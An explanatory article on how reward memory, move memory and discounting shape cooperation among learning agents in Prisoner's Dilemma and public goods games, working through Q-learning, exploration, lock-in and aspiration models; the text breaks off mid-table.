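# How memory of past rewards affects cooperation among learning agents

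## Social dilemmas, learning from rewards, and what memory means

In a social dilemma, all players do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects, yet each player does better by defecting or has reason to defect out of temptation or fear. Overfishing and skimping on a shared bill are examples. Classical game theory studies what fully informed, rational players would do. Other research studies players who know much less. They try an action, receive a payoff, and lean towards actions that have brought high payoffs so far. Whether such learners come to cooperate depends partly on how much of their past they remember, and in what form.

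Published findings conflict on how memory affects cooperation. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023) found that simulated populations cooperate more when individuals take more of their past payoffs into account. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that language models playing repeated games mostly cooperate less when they can look back over more rounds.

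Some of this disagreement arises only because the papers use "memory" to mean different things. Glynatsi and colleagues increase the number of recent payoffs that an individual considers when deciding whether to copy someone else's strategy, while Liu and colleagues lengthen the list of past decisions in a model's prompt. An agent can have a lot of one kind of memory and none of the other, so both findings could be right. But the games and the learners also differ, and even for a single kind of memory, there are reasons why lengthening it could either help or hurt cooperation.

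### Two games

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the Prisoner's Dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation pays each a reward R and mutual defection pays each a punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P ≥ S, usually with the further condition 2R > T + S, which ensures that two players cannot do better by taking turns at exploiting each other. An example from Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, has these payoffs once multiplied by ten:

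| Payoff to a player who... | if the other cooperates | if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| defects | 8 | 2 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting raises a player's own payoff, by 3 against a cooperator and by 2 against a defector. But two defectors get only 2 each, while two cooperators get 5 each. Many evolutionary models use a simpler version called the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up c to provide the other player with a larger benefit b. Its payoffs are R = b − c, T = b, P = 0 and S = −c, so defecting always raises a player's own payoff by exactly c.

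A public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Four players each hold one unit and either contribute it to a common pool or keep it. The pool is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among all four, whether or not they contributed, so each contributed unit returns 0.4 to every player, including the one who gave it.

| Other players contributing | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
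|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Each player gets 1.6 if all contribute and 1 if all keep. A lone free-rider gets 2.2, and a lone contributor gets 0.4. Whatever the others do, keeping earns a player 0.6 more than contributing. Laboratory experiments often use these proportions. For example, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, used groups of four and the same multiplier, but gave each person 20 monetary units instead of one.

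The table also shows why memory matters. A player's own choice changes the payoff by 0.6, while the choices of the other three can change it by as much as 1.2. Suppose a player contributed in rounds when everyone else did and kept in rounds when nobody contributed. The player's records show 1.6 for contributing and 1.0 for keeping, so a learner that relies on them will contribute. If the player instead contributed alone and kept while the others contributed, the records show 0.4 for contributing and 2.2 for keeping. The game is the same in both cases, and keeping earns 0.6 more in any single round. What the learner does next can therefore depend on which past rounds are still in the record and how heavily they count.

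### Learning from payoffs alone

Payoff-based learning, also known as "completely uncoupled" learning, means changing behaviour using only one's own past actions and the payoffs they brought. In the formal definition in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (Talebi, 2013), the probabilities with which a player chooses among actions at time t depend only on that player's own actions and realised payoffs up to t − 1. The player does not need to know the payoff table, the other players' moves, or even how many other players there are.

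The definition leaves open how the learner uses that record. A common method keeps one running estimate per action, Q, and after each payoff r moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q), which is the same as Q ← (1 − α)Q + αr.

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. If a player in the public goods game has an estimate of 1.0 for contributing, then contributes alone and receives 0.4, the estimate drops to 0.94 with α = 0.1 but only to 0.994 with α = 0.01.

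Applying the formula repeatedly makes the estimate a weighted sum of past payoffs and the initial estimate. The newest payoff has weight α, and each later update multiplies that weight by 1 − α, so a payoff k rounds old has weight α(1 − α)^k. The initial estimate has the remaining weight, which is (1 − α)^n after n updates. A payoff's weight halves when (1 − α)^k = 1/2, so the half-life is k = ln 2 / −ln(1 − α) rounds, or about 7 rounds at α = 0.1 and 69 at α = 0.01. At α = 1, the learner remembers only the last payoff.

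A low learning rate therefore means a long reward memory, but also that each payoff has little influence at first. At α = 0.01, the latest payoff has a tenth of the weight it has at α = 0.1, and the slow learner gives more weight than the fast one only to payoffs at least about 25 rounds old.

The method stores only one number per action, but every past payoff affects that number. How far back a learner's memory reaches is therefore separate from how much it has to store. In Talebi's terms, a rule has R-recall if it conditions play on only the last R periods. A rule has finite memory if it needs only a limited number of internal states, though these may carry traces of events from any distance back.

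A learner facing a fixed but noisy source of payoffs does well to weight them all equally, by setting α = 1/n at the nth payoff. With a constant α, the estimate never settles on the true average while payoffs vary, according to the textbook chapter *13.3 Temporal Differences*. A constant α can still be worth using because recent payoffs are often better evidence. This is usually the case when several agents learn together, because each agent's improvement changes the environment the others face, as Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*. A payoff from 200 rounds ago may reflect co-players who no longer behave that way. A shorter memory therefore helps a learner track change, but makes it overreact to a single bad round that a longer memory would average out.

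The meaning of α varies between studies. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), α = 0 means that only the current round counts, and values near 1 bring in the whole past, the reverse of the usual convention. Some learners compare each payoff with an aspiration level, a standard of what is good enough, rather than comparing actions with each other. This level may be a running average of earlier payoffs.

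### Reward memory, move memory and foresight

Three separate settings of an agent can look like "memory" in a summary of results.

| Setting | What it controls | Shortest case |
|---|---|---|
| Reward memory | how many past payoffs, and with what weights, enter the judgement of an action or strategy | α = 1: only the last payoff counts |
| Move memory | how many past rounds of actions the next choice can depend on | none: the agent cannot respond to what anyone did |
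| Discount factor, γ | how much future rewards count | γ = 0: only the immediate payoff counts |

In research on move memory, a reactive strategy considers only the co-player's previous move, while a memory-one strategy also considers the player's own. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) treats this as a difference in how much input a strategy requires. Memory-n strategies consider the last n rounds. With two players and two actions, each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 possible histories at n = 1, 16 at n = 2 and 64 at n = 3. A deterministic strategy fixes one response to each history, so there are 16 such strategies at n = 1 and 65,536 at n = 2. *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe, 2024) attributes the scarcity of exact results on longer memories to this growth.

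Two players can remember the same number of past moves but act on different information about them. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) compares strategies that use the order of the co-player's last n moves with "counting" strategies, which use only how many of those moves were cooperative.

An agent uses move memory to tell situations apart and reward memory to judge which action is worth taking in each. Glynatsi and colleagues point out that many evolutionary models treat the two inconsistently. In these models, players can recall only the last round when choosing a move, but they can compare exact average payoffs over many rounds and many partners when choosing a strategy.

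Memory of payoffs and memory of moves can overlap, because a payoff can reveal what others did. All four payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma above are different, so a player who remembers receiving 0 can work out that the other defected. In the public goods game, a player can work out how many others contributed from its own action and payoff. How an agent uses a remembered payoff determines which kind of memory it is, so a payoff used as a cue for the next move works as move memory.

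Reward memory is also easy to confuse with the discount factor because the arithmetic is nearly the same. An agent with discount factor γ gives weight γ^k to a reward k rounds ahead. That weight halves in about 7 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 69 at γ = 0.99, the same rates at which past payoffs lose weight at α = 0.1 and α = 0.01. But the discount factor applies to future rewards rather than past ones, so an agent can have a long memory and a short planning horizon, or the reverse.

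Language model agents don't fit this scheme well. In experiments like those of Liu and colleagues, they have no learning rate, and the model itself doesn't change during play. The experimenter controls the history length (HL), which is the number of past rounds shown to the agent in its prompt. This is closest to move memory, but a model that has the rules and the moves can also reconstruct the payoffs, and nobody sets how much weight it gives to an old round.

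### Exploration and Q-learning

A learner that always picks the action with the highest estimate can settle on the wrong action early and stay with it. If its estimate is 0.9 for contributing and 1.0 for keeping, it keeps. As long as it keeps, its estimate for contributing stays at 0.9, because the learner updates an estimate only when it takes that action. Exploration means trying an action that currently looks worse to learn what reward it brings. The usual method, ε-greedy, picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimate. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the learner tries the worse-looking one in about 1 round in 20.

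The half-lives above assume an update in every round. When a learner rarely takes an action, its memory of that action's rewards lasts for many rounds, even if α is high. If it takes the action once in 20 rounds, a half-life of seven updates lasts about 140 rounds, and at α = 0.01 the half-life is nearly 1,400 rounds.

Exploration in a social dilemma also poses a problem that a solitary learner would not face. A player who tries contributing while the other three keep gets 0.4, and correctly learns that contributing alone is bad. All four would have to try contributing at about the same time to discover that joint contribution yields 1.6. This is one route to lock-in, a state of general defection that the agents do not leave through their own learning, or leave only after a very long time.

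Q-learning extends the running average in two ways. It keeps a separate estimate for each action in each situation, or "state", and it estimates long-run reward instead of the next payoff alone. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, give the standard update, in which s is the current state, a the action, r the payoff and s′ the state that follows:

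Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. Consider a learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma whose state is the pair of moves from the last round, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Both players cooperated in the last round, and the learner's estimate for defecting in that state is 40. It now defects while the other player cooperates again, and it receives 8, the highest payoff in the table. The new state is "I defected, the other cooperated", where the learner's highest estimate is 30. The bracket therefore equals 8 + 0.9 × 30 = 35, and the updated estimate is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 35 = 39.5.

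The estimate for defecting falls even though defecting has just earned the maximum, because the learner expects worse to follow. All three settings appear in this step. With an α of 0.01, the estimate would have moved only to 39.95. With a γ of 0, the bracket would have left out future rewards and kept only the 8. The state, here one round of move memory, lets the learner treat "after mutual cooperation" and "after I exploited someone" as different situations.

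A Q-learner with a single state adds the same future term to the target for every action. Against co-players whose behaviour stays fixed, its estimate for defection therefore settles above its estimate for cooperation by exactly the one-round advantage, however large γ is. With a single state and γ = 0, Q-learning reduces to the running average. The designer chooses what the state includes. Zheng and colleagues note that early studies often let agents perceive only their own previous action, while later ones added information about neighbours.

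Q-learning provably converges to the right values for a single learner in an unchanging environment with finitely many states and actions, under suitable conditions on α. When other agents are learning too, their changing behavior changes the environment, so this guarantee no longer applies. Researchers therefore have to rely largely on experiments and special-purpose mathematics to find out how Q-learning behaves in social dilemmas.

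### What repetition makes possible

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the only equilibrium. Repeating the game can change this only if players can base their moves on past ones. They can then answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, which biologists call direct reciprocity. If a player's move does not affect the other player's later moves, defecting every round remains the best reply.

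Its best-known form is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It needs one round of move memory and no reward memory. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ = 0.9, so it lasts ten rounds on average. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns 5 per round, or 50 in total. Steady defection earns 8 once and 2 in every later round, or about 26. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 8, then 0, then 8 again, and so on, or about 42. Steady cooperation earns the most of the three, and with these payoffs it does so whenever δ exceeds 0.6. In the donation game the threshold is c/b.

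The continuation probability δ is a property of the game, but it resembles the learner's discount factor γ because a round that may never happen counts for less.

When two players use tit-for-tat, one mistaken defection sends them into alternating retaliation. Generous tit-for-tat ends this cycle by sometimes cooperating after a defection. Retaliation is also a problem in groups, because a player who withholds a contribution to punish one free-rider also reduces the payoffs of the other two players by 0.4 each, though they may have done nothing wrong.

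*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) notes that mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated game, alongside any equilibria of conditional cooperation. Learners may therefore not find cooperation even when it can sustain itself. A player facing tit-for-tat earns 8 for a first defection, and the resulting loss comes only in later rounds, when the player may be taking a different action. To connect the defection to that loss, the learner needs some combination of move memory, foresight and enough reward memory to compare whole strategies.

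### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models can settle a question for an entire class of learners. Shah and Marden, for instance, construct two games in which a player receives identical payoffs although the best action for the group differs, so no payoff-based rule can tell the games apart. But these models are idealised, and many theorems describe endless play or exploration that shrinks towards zero. Simulations are the cleanest test of reward memory because researchers can change α and hold everything else fixed, but the results apply only to the algorithms and settings tested. In experiments with people, researchers cannot set a learning rate, but they can control information. Burton-Chellew and Guérin showed some groups only their own earnings and others only their groupmates' decisions. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew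 and West, 2022), participants put virtual coins into a box without knowing that they were playing a social game. Such experiments last tens of rounds at most, too few to reveal slow effects of memory. With language models, researchers can set the history exactly, and can even replace it with an invented one of the same length, as Liu and colleagues did. But the models have been trained on text about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so their behaviour does not depend only on the rounds they have played. In studies of pricing algorithms, the players are sellers, and cooperation means keeping prices high at the buyers' expense. Researchers know every parameter in simulated markets, but in real ones they typically observe prices and have to infer what the software remembers.

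## Mathematical models of how learners become stuck in defection

If nobody reacts to what a player did in earlier rounds, remembering payoffs accurately discourages cooperation. In the public goods game with four players, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 0.6 whatever the other three do. A learner with perfect averages for both actions would find this difference and stop contributing. Contributing can look better only if the averages are wrong, for example because the other players happened to give more in the rounds when the learner contributed. A longer memory reduces the effect of such coincidences.

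### How much memory it takes to notice that free-riding pays

The errors come from the other players' choices. Suppose each of the N − 1 others contributes with probability 1/2, independently in every round. The number of contributors among them then has variance (N − 1)/4. Each contribution adds 0.4 to everyone's payoff, so for a player who sticks to one action the payoff has variance

σ² = 0.4² × (N − 1)/4 = 0.04(N − 1).

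With three others, the standard deviation σ is about 0.35. With 99 others and the same return of 0.4 per unit, it is about 2.0, more than three times the 0.6 difference the learner has to detect.

Now let the learner average n payoffs from contributing and n from keeping. The gap between the two averages is 0.6 in expectation, with a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). If 0.6 is to be two standard deviations, so that the learner ranks the actions wrongly only about 2% of the time, it needs

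n = 8σ²/0.6² ≈ 0.9(N − 1)

payoffs per action. That is about 3 in a group of four and 88 in a group of 100.

Once its starting value has little effect, a running estimate with a constant learning rate α is as noisy as a plain average of (2 − α)/α payoffs. That is 1 payoff at α = 1, 19 at α = 0.1 and 199 at α = 0.01.

| Chance of ranking contributing above keeping | 4 players | 100 players |
|---|---|---|
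| α = 1 | 11% | 42% |
| α = 0.1 | almost 0 | 18% |
| α = 0.01 | almost 0 | 0.1% |

A longer reward memory helps a learner in a large group discover free-riding sooner, provided that the others behave steadily and the learner keeps trying both actions. In a small group, a few payoffs are enough, and a low learning rate α, which gives a longer memory, can delay the discovery. If a learner's initial estimate for contributing is 0.6 above its estimate for keeping, it needs about 7 updates of each action to rank keeping higher at α = 0.1, and about 69 at α = 0.01.

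Averaging removes independent noise but not drift. If, on average, 1.5 more of the others contributed in rounds when the player contributed than in rounds when it kept, the 0.6 advantage of keeping disappears from its records. In a group of 100, that takes a shift of 1.5 percentage points in the others' contribution rate. A long memory is more exposed to drift because it reaches further back.

### Kinds of lock-in

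Defection can persist for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The simplest is that defection is the better reply. Barfuss (2024), in *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, gives a definition of a social dilemma, dating back to Dawes in 1980, in which a cooperator can always gain by switching to defection, whatever the rest of the group does. Learners in such a game who try cooperating again will only confirm that it earns them less reward, so more exploration and better averages don't help. The remedy is to change the payoffs or make the others' later moves depend on what a player does now.

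Learners can also keep defecting because they have stopped trying cooperation and so no longer update their estimate of its reward, even if their partner would now reciprocate. Exploration can help in this case, but often only if several players explore at once.

An absorbing state is one that learners cannot leave under the rules of the model. Whether a state is absorbing may depend on a single parameter. For example, two Q-learners that never explore can defect forever because of an outdated estimate. If they explore even rarely, they can leave that state, although this may take longer than any experiment runs.

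### A model with an absorbing state

Lipowski, Gontarek and Ausloos (2008), in *Statistical mechanics approach to a reinforcement learning model with memory*, built a two-player model with a true absorbing state of defection. Each player stores the partner's last l moves. If n of them were cooperative, the player cooperates with probability

1 − exp(−bn/l),

where b sets how strongly players respond to past cooperation. At b = 2, a player cooperates with probability 0.86 if all the remembered moves were cooperative, 0.63 if half were, and 0 if none were. Once both memories hold nothing but defections, both players are certain to defect, so their memories never change again.

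When l is large, the remembered share n/l stays close to the partner's actual rate of cooperation. Two players who settle at the same rate p must then satisfy

p = 1 − exp(−bp).

General defection, p = 0, always solves this equation. Near zero the right-hand side is roughly bp, and its slope falls as p grows, so for b ≤ 1 there is no other solution. For b > 1 there is also a positive solution, about 0.58 for b = 1.5 and 0.80 for b = 2. One cooperative move stays in the partner's memory for l rounds. When cooperation is rare, it adds about b/l to the partner's chance of cooperating in each of those rounds, so it leads to about b cooperative moves in return. Below b = 1 cooperation dies out, as an infection does when each case causes less than one new case.

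With a finite memory, the cooperative solution is only temporary, even for b > 1. The players enter the absorbing state as soon as both defect l times in a row. If they remember only cooperation, the probability that both defect in all of the next l rounds is exactly exp(−b(l + 1)). At b = 2, that is about 1 in 400 for l = 2 and 1 in 1.2 million for l = 6. Longer memory delays absorption because a single cooperative move in the last l rounds keeps the probability of further cooperation above zero.

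Lipowski and colleagues solved the two-round case exactly by tracking the probability of each of the 16 combinations of the two players' memories, which symmetry reduces to 10. Both memories can lose their last record of cooperation when each player remembers a defection from the last round and a cooperative move from the round before. This happens if both players then defect, which has probability exp(−b), or 13.5% at b = 2 and 1.8% at b = 4. In the exact solution for b = 2, cooperation rises briefly and then declines. At b = 4 it appears to level off over the period calculated, though it too must eventually decay. A simpler approximation, which treats successive moves as independent, predicts lasting cooperation in both cases.

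Lipowski and colleagues also ran the model with the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. When both players had memories of equal length and b = 1.5, longer memories brought higher average payoffs over 100,000 runs. But when a player with l = 5 met one with l = 10, the player with the shorter memory eventually earned more, although it could earn less at first.

The shape of the response rule explains this advantage. Suppose a partner cooperates in a random half of all rounds, and b = 2. A player with a very long memory always sees a share of about one half and cooperates with probability 0.63. A player who remembers one round sees either full cooperation or none, so it cooperates with probability 0.86 or 0, which averages only 0.43. Players with short memories therefore cooperate less with the same partner, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma the player who cooperates less earns more than the other.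 When these two players meet, the one with the short memory cooperates in about 61% of rounds in the long run and earns 2.78 per round, while the other cooperates in about 70% and earns 2.30. Two players with very long memories would earn 2.76 each, so a player gains almost nothing from a short memory and mostly hurts its partner. Cooperation is also more fragile, because the threshold rises from b = 1 for two long-memory players to about b = 1.35 for the mixed pair.

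The players in this model remember their partner's moves, but payoffs don't affect what they do, so they don't learn from rewards, despite the paper's title. The model is therefore evidence that a longer memory of moves can delay lock-in among players who reciprocate, but it gives no reason to expect the same from a longer memory of payoffs.

### Learning equations with forgetting

Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, modelled learners that do remember payoffs. Each learner keeps a score Q for every action, which changes by

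Q ← (1 − α)Q + r,

and it chooses action i with probability x_i proportional to exp(βQ_i), where β sets how sharply it favours high scores. Here α is a rate of forgetting. Unlike in the running average, it doesn't multiply the new payoff, so a learner with α = 0 adds up everything it has ever earned. If learning is slow compared with play, the probabilities follow

(1/x_i) dx_i/dt = β(R_i − R̄) + α Σ_j x_j ln(x_j/x_i),

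where R_i is the average payoff of action i and R̄ the learner's average over all its actions. The first term makes better-than-average actions more common. On its own it gives the replicator equation, which biologists use for natural selection. The second term comes from forgetting. It grows without limit as an action becomes rare, so it stops any action from disappearing.

Sato and Crutchfield's worked example was rock-paper-scissors, but their equation is easy to apply to the public goods game, where the payoff gap is always 0.6. If x is the probability of contributing, the two terms balance when

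ln((1 − x)/x) = 0.6β/α.

With β = 1, the learner ends up contributing 27% of the time at α = 0.6, 5% at α = 0.2 and 0.2% at α = 0.1. With perfect memory, x falls towards zero. In this model, a longer reward memory means less cooperation. But forgetting preserves cooperation only as residual randomness. It doesn't reward anyone for cooperating, and the cooperation rate never exceeds one half.

Even this effect depends on whether the update multiplies the new payoff by α. The running average from the previous section does, so its estimates settle at the true average payoffs however fast the learner forgets. The balance becomes ln((1 − x)/x) = 0.6β, which gives 35% cooperation at β = 1 for every learning rate. In Sato and Crutchfield's version, a long memory drives out cooperation because payoffs accumulate in the scores, which enlarges defection's constant advantage.

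The equation also leaves out lock-in caused by outdated estimates, because it assumes that each action's score follows its average payoff, however rarely the learner takes that action. *Scale-free memory model for multiagent reinforcement learning* (Lubashevsky and Kanemoto, 2009) makes this assumption explicit by dividing each payoff by the probability of the action that earned it.

In most models, the weight of a payoff falls exponentially with its age t, as exp(−t/T), where T is the span of the memory. Lubashevsky and Kanemoto argued that human memory fits a power law better, with weights proportional to t^(−z). People distinguish sharply between an event from yesterday and one from a week ago, but hardly at all between two events from a month ago that were six days apart. Lubashevsky and Kanemoto also analysed rock-paper-scissors, but the form of the weights would matter in a dilemma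 as well. Under exponential forgetting, a constant disadvantage of 0.6 adds up to a finite total, so some cooperation survives. With power-law weights and z below 1, the total keeps growing and cooperation slowly dies out, even though each payoff fades from memory.

These calculations assume that the game and the payoff gap stay the same. Marsili, Mulet and colleagues, in *Learning to coordinate in a complex and non-stationary world*, studied what happens when they don't. They used a version of the minority game, in which many agents choose between two actions and those on the less popular side win. The game is a coordination problem and not a social dilemma, since neither action is better in itself. At each step the world is in one of P states. Every agent has two fixed strategies, each prescribing an action for every state, and it scores them by

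U ← (1 − λ/P)U + u/P,

where u is the payoff the strategy would have earned. A larger λ means a shorter memory, and λ = 0 means that the agent forgets nothing. Agents score the strategy they didn't play as well, which goes beyond payoff-based learning.

When the environment did not change, agents coordinated well if their memories were long enough. Past a critical value of λ, about 0.46 times the agents' sensitivity to the scores, they played no better than at random. Even below this value, some groups that started from zero scores never coordinated. Marsili and colleagues then replaced one of the states with a new one every 1,000 steps. Agents at λ = 2.5 adapted, apart from occasional lapses. Agents at λ = 3.5 coordinated at first, then lost coordination and regained it only briefly. The best results came from a finite memory, long enough to average out the noise but short enough to forget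 states that no longer existed. This supports using a memory of intermediate length when the environment changes, but in a social dilemma, an agent that averages out the noise may learn more accurately that defection pays.

### Q-learners without memory of moves

Q-learners update only the estimated value of the action they take, so outdated estimates matter again. For example, suppose two learners play the previous section's Prisoner's Dilemma, with R = 5, P = 2, T = 8 and S = 0. They don't remember past moves, their learning rate α is 0.1 and their discount factor γ is 0. Each tries the action it estimates to be worse once in 1,000 rounds.

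Suppose both learners cooperate, with estimates of 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. One learner tries defecting once, receives a reward of 8, and raises its estimate for defecting to 2.6. It goes back to cooperating, but the higher estimate stays because the learner updates it only when it defects. After seven trials, or about 7,000 rounds, the estimate for defecting exceeds 5. The learner now exploits its partner, whose estimate for cooperating drops sharply, and before long both defect.

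Returning to cooperation is much harder. A learner that tries cooperating alone gets 0, which pushes its estimate for cooperating towards 0. It gets 5 only in a joint trial, when both learners try cooperating in the same round, and this happens about once in a million rounds. Starting from an estimate of 0, escape would take five joint trials with hardly any lone trials in between, but each learner makes about 1,000 lone trials for every joint trial. A smaller α, which gives past rewards more weight, makes both cooperation and defection last longer. At α = 0.01, cooperation lasts for 69 trials of defection instead of 7, but escaping from defection takes 51 joint trials instead of 5. At any α above 0.4, a single joint trial is enough to escape.

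Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, proved a general version of this result. Their theorems cover two Q-learners that don't remember past moves, with any learning rate and any discount factor below 1, in a class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the learners never explore, they always end up repeating either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on their initial values and chance, and both can be absorbing. If they explore at a constant rate ε, they can leave either state. As ε shrinks towards zero, only mutual defection keeps a positive share of their time, which makes it the only stochastically stable state. This is because the learners can leave every other lasting state through a series of explorations by one learner at a time, but to leave mutual defection, both must explore at the same time at least once. The initial values don't affect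 these long-run shares.

The theorem depends on the learners using ε-greedy exploration, in which the chance of trying an action is the same however bad the action looks. Under Boltzmann exploration, that chance falls exponentially as the gap between the actions' estimated values grows, so learners rarely leave a cooperative state in which defection looks much worse. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, derived a formula in the learning rate and the payoffs that determines whether learners without move memory end up cooperating or defecting as their rate of experimentation approaches zero. According to Xu and Zhao, this analysis takes γ = 0 and shows that mutual cooperation can be stochastically stable under Boltzmann exploration.

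*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) reaches a related result for learners that test their beliefs about one another and explore less when they are doing well. In the simplest case, the states that persist are the approximate equilibria in which the worst-off player does best. This can favour cooperation only if some cooperative behaviour is an equilibrium.

Long-run theorems can also be misleading about what happens in practice, because the outcomes they predict may take an extremely long time to arrive. Xu and Zhao approximated the path to defection as a random walk. A low learning rate, which gives learners a longer memory of rewards, makes each step smaller, so they need more steps. But it also weakens an effect that slows the walk. Every update adds the discounted value of the learner's best action to the estimate for the action it just tried, so with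 a high γ even a poor action can look better after being tried. The net effect depends on the temptation to defect. Xu and Zhao's payoffs, rescaled so that mutual cooperation yields 1 and being exploited yields 0, give defection a fixed advantage. With γ = 0.99 and an advantage of 0.43, a longer memory always slowed the fall into defection. With an advantage of 0.25, lengthening the memory first slowed the fall, then sped it up, then slowed it again.

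### Q-learners that remember one round

A learner that can see the last round's moves can hold a strategy that makes defection costly. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied how such learners get from defection to win-stay, lose-shift. This strategy cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round, and defects otherwise. When two players use it, a defection after mutual cooperation brings T now and P in the next round, after which both cooperate again. Cooperating brings R twice. The strategy can therefore hold up if

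(1 + γ)R > T + γP, or γ > (T − R)/(R − P).

With payoffs of 5, 0, 8 and 2, this would require γ > 1, which is impossible. The only other cooperative strategy that can sustain itself among these learners is grim trigger, which never cooperates again after a defection and so breaks down when learners explore. Bertrand and colleagues ran their experiments on a game with much less temptation to defect. On a scale where R = 1 and S = 0, it has T = 1.11 and P = 0.11, so any γ above 0.125 is enough. They set γ to 0.6.

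The first theorem concerns learners that never explore. It assumes that both learners start out defecting in every situation, that the last round was mutual defection, and that the initial values are optimistic, within certain limits. It also assumes self-play, meaning that both players act on the same table of estimates.

While both players defect in this game, their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 0.11/(1 − 0.6) = 0.28. They can escape only if their initial estimate for cooperating after mutual defection is higher than this. If it is 0.5, for example, both players cooperate in the same round once the estimate for defecting drops below 0.5, because they share the table. After mutual cooperation they still prefer to defect, so they alternate between the two joint moves. This lowers the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation towards 1.11. If the estimate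 for continuing to cooperate, which has not yet been updated, is above that, say at 1.5, the players eventually switch to cooperating. They have now reached win-stay, lose-shift, and they stay there as this estimate rises towards 2.5. If the initial estimate for cooperating after mutual defection had been 0.2 instead of 0.5, they would have defected forever.

A second theorem allows a small amount of exploration and keeps the other assumptions. For any probability below 1, the learners reach a cooperative strategy with at least that probability if α and ε are small enough. "Cooperative" here includes the intermediate strategy of alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The time needed grows in proportion to 1/α, so a long reward memory makes the escape from defection slower. It also makes the escape more reliable, because a few exploratory moves can't change the estimates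 much.

Bertrand and colleagues name self-play as the main limitation of their proofs. In self-play, both learners share one table of estimates, so neither cooperates alone when they follow it, which solves the hardest part of the problem. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2022) reports simulations in which two separate learners also cooperated, up to 80% of the time, when exploration was low, the learning rate was small and future rewards had a high weight. Each learner had its own strategy and remembered one round of moves. Random fluctuations in learning doubled the final rate of cooperation.

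Separate learners that never stop exploring may never become permanently stuck in either defection or cooperation. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, analysed learners that remember one round of moves and have a constant learning rate α and exploration rate ε. They proved that, for any initial values and a small enough α, play repeatedly returns to every pair of strategies in which each is the best reply to some strategy. General defection is one such pair, so the learners repeatedly enter and leave it, and how stuck they are depends on the share of time they spend there.

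No exact formula for this share exists, so Meylahn and Schäfer used a rule of thumb. A pair of strategies should last longer if chance errors in the estimates are less likely to reverse a player's preference, which depends on how far the best action is ahead in the situation where its lead is smallest. When exploration is rare, the smallest lead under win-stay, lose-shift is proportional to (1 + γ)R − T − γP, and under general defection it is proportional to P − S. Cooperation should therefore predominate if

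γ > (T + P − R − S)/(R − P).

In Bertrand and colleagues' game, this means a γ above 0.25, twice the minimum at which win-stay, lose-shift can sustain itself. With ε = 0.1, the full formula raises the threshold to about 0.31. The rule predicted well which behaviour would dominate in simulations of 13,680 parameter combinations. It doesn't contain α, and for these learners the length of the reward memory mainly affects how long the shares take to settle, which can be more than 200 million rounds when α and ε are small.

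## Mathematical models of learners that judge payoffs against a remembered standard

Q-learners have trouble leaving mutual defection because a player who tries cooperating alone gets less than by defecting. Learners that compare each payoff with a standard, instead of comparing actions with each other, can leave it together. If both players' standards are above the payoff from mutual defection, both are dissatisfied and may switch to cooperation in the same round. This depends on how long their standards stay above that payoff.

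### Repeat what satisfied you, change what did not

Under the simplest rule, win-stay, lose-shift, a player repeats its action if the payoff r is at least as high as its aspiration level A, and otherwise switches. It then updates the aspiration:

A ← (1 − α)A + αr.

This is the same running average that payoff-based learners can keep for each action, so the weight on the old level, 1 − α, again determines how long the memory lasts.

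In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 8, 5, 2 and 0, a player with an aspiration between 2 and 5 is satisfied with 8 or 5 and dissatisfied with 2 or 0. It then plays win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that Q-learners with one round of move memory can also learn. The player's latest payoff serves as its move memory, and its aspiration is its reward memory.

Suppose two such players start in mutual defection with α = 0.1.

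| Starting aspiration | Round | Moves | Payoff to each | Next move | New aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | both defect | 2 | switch | 3.80 |
| 4 | 2 | both cooperate | 5 | stay | 3.92 |
| 4 | 3 | both cooperate | 5 | stay | 4.03 |
| 1.5 | 1 | both defect | 2 | stay | 1.55 |
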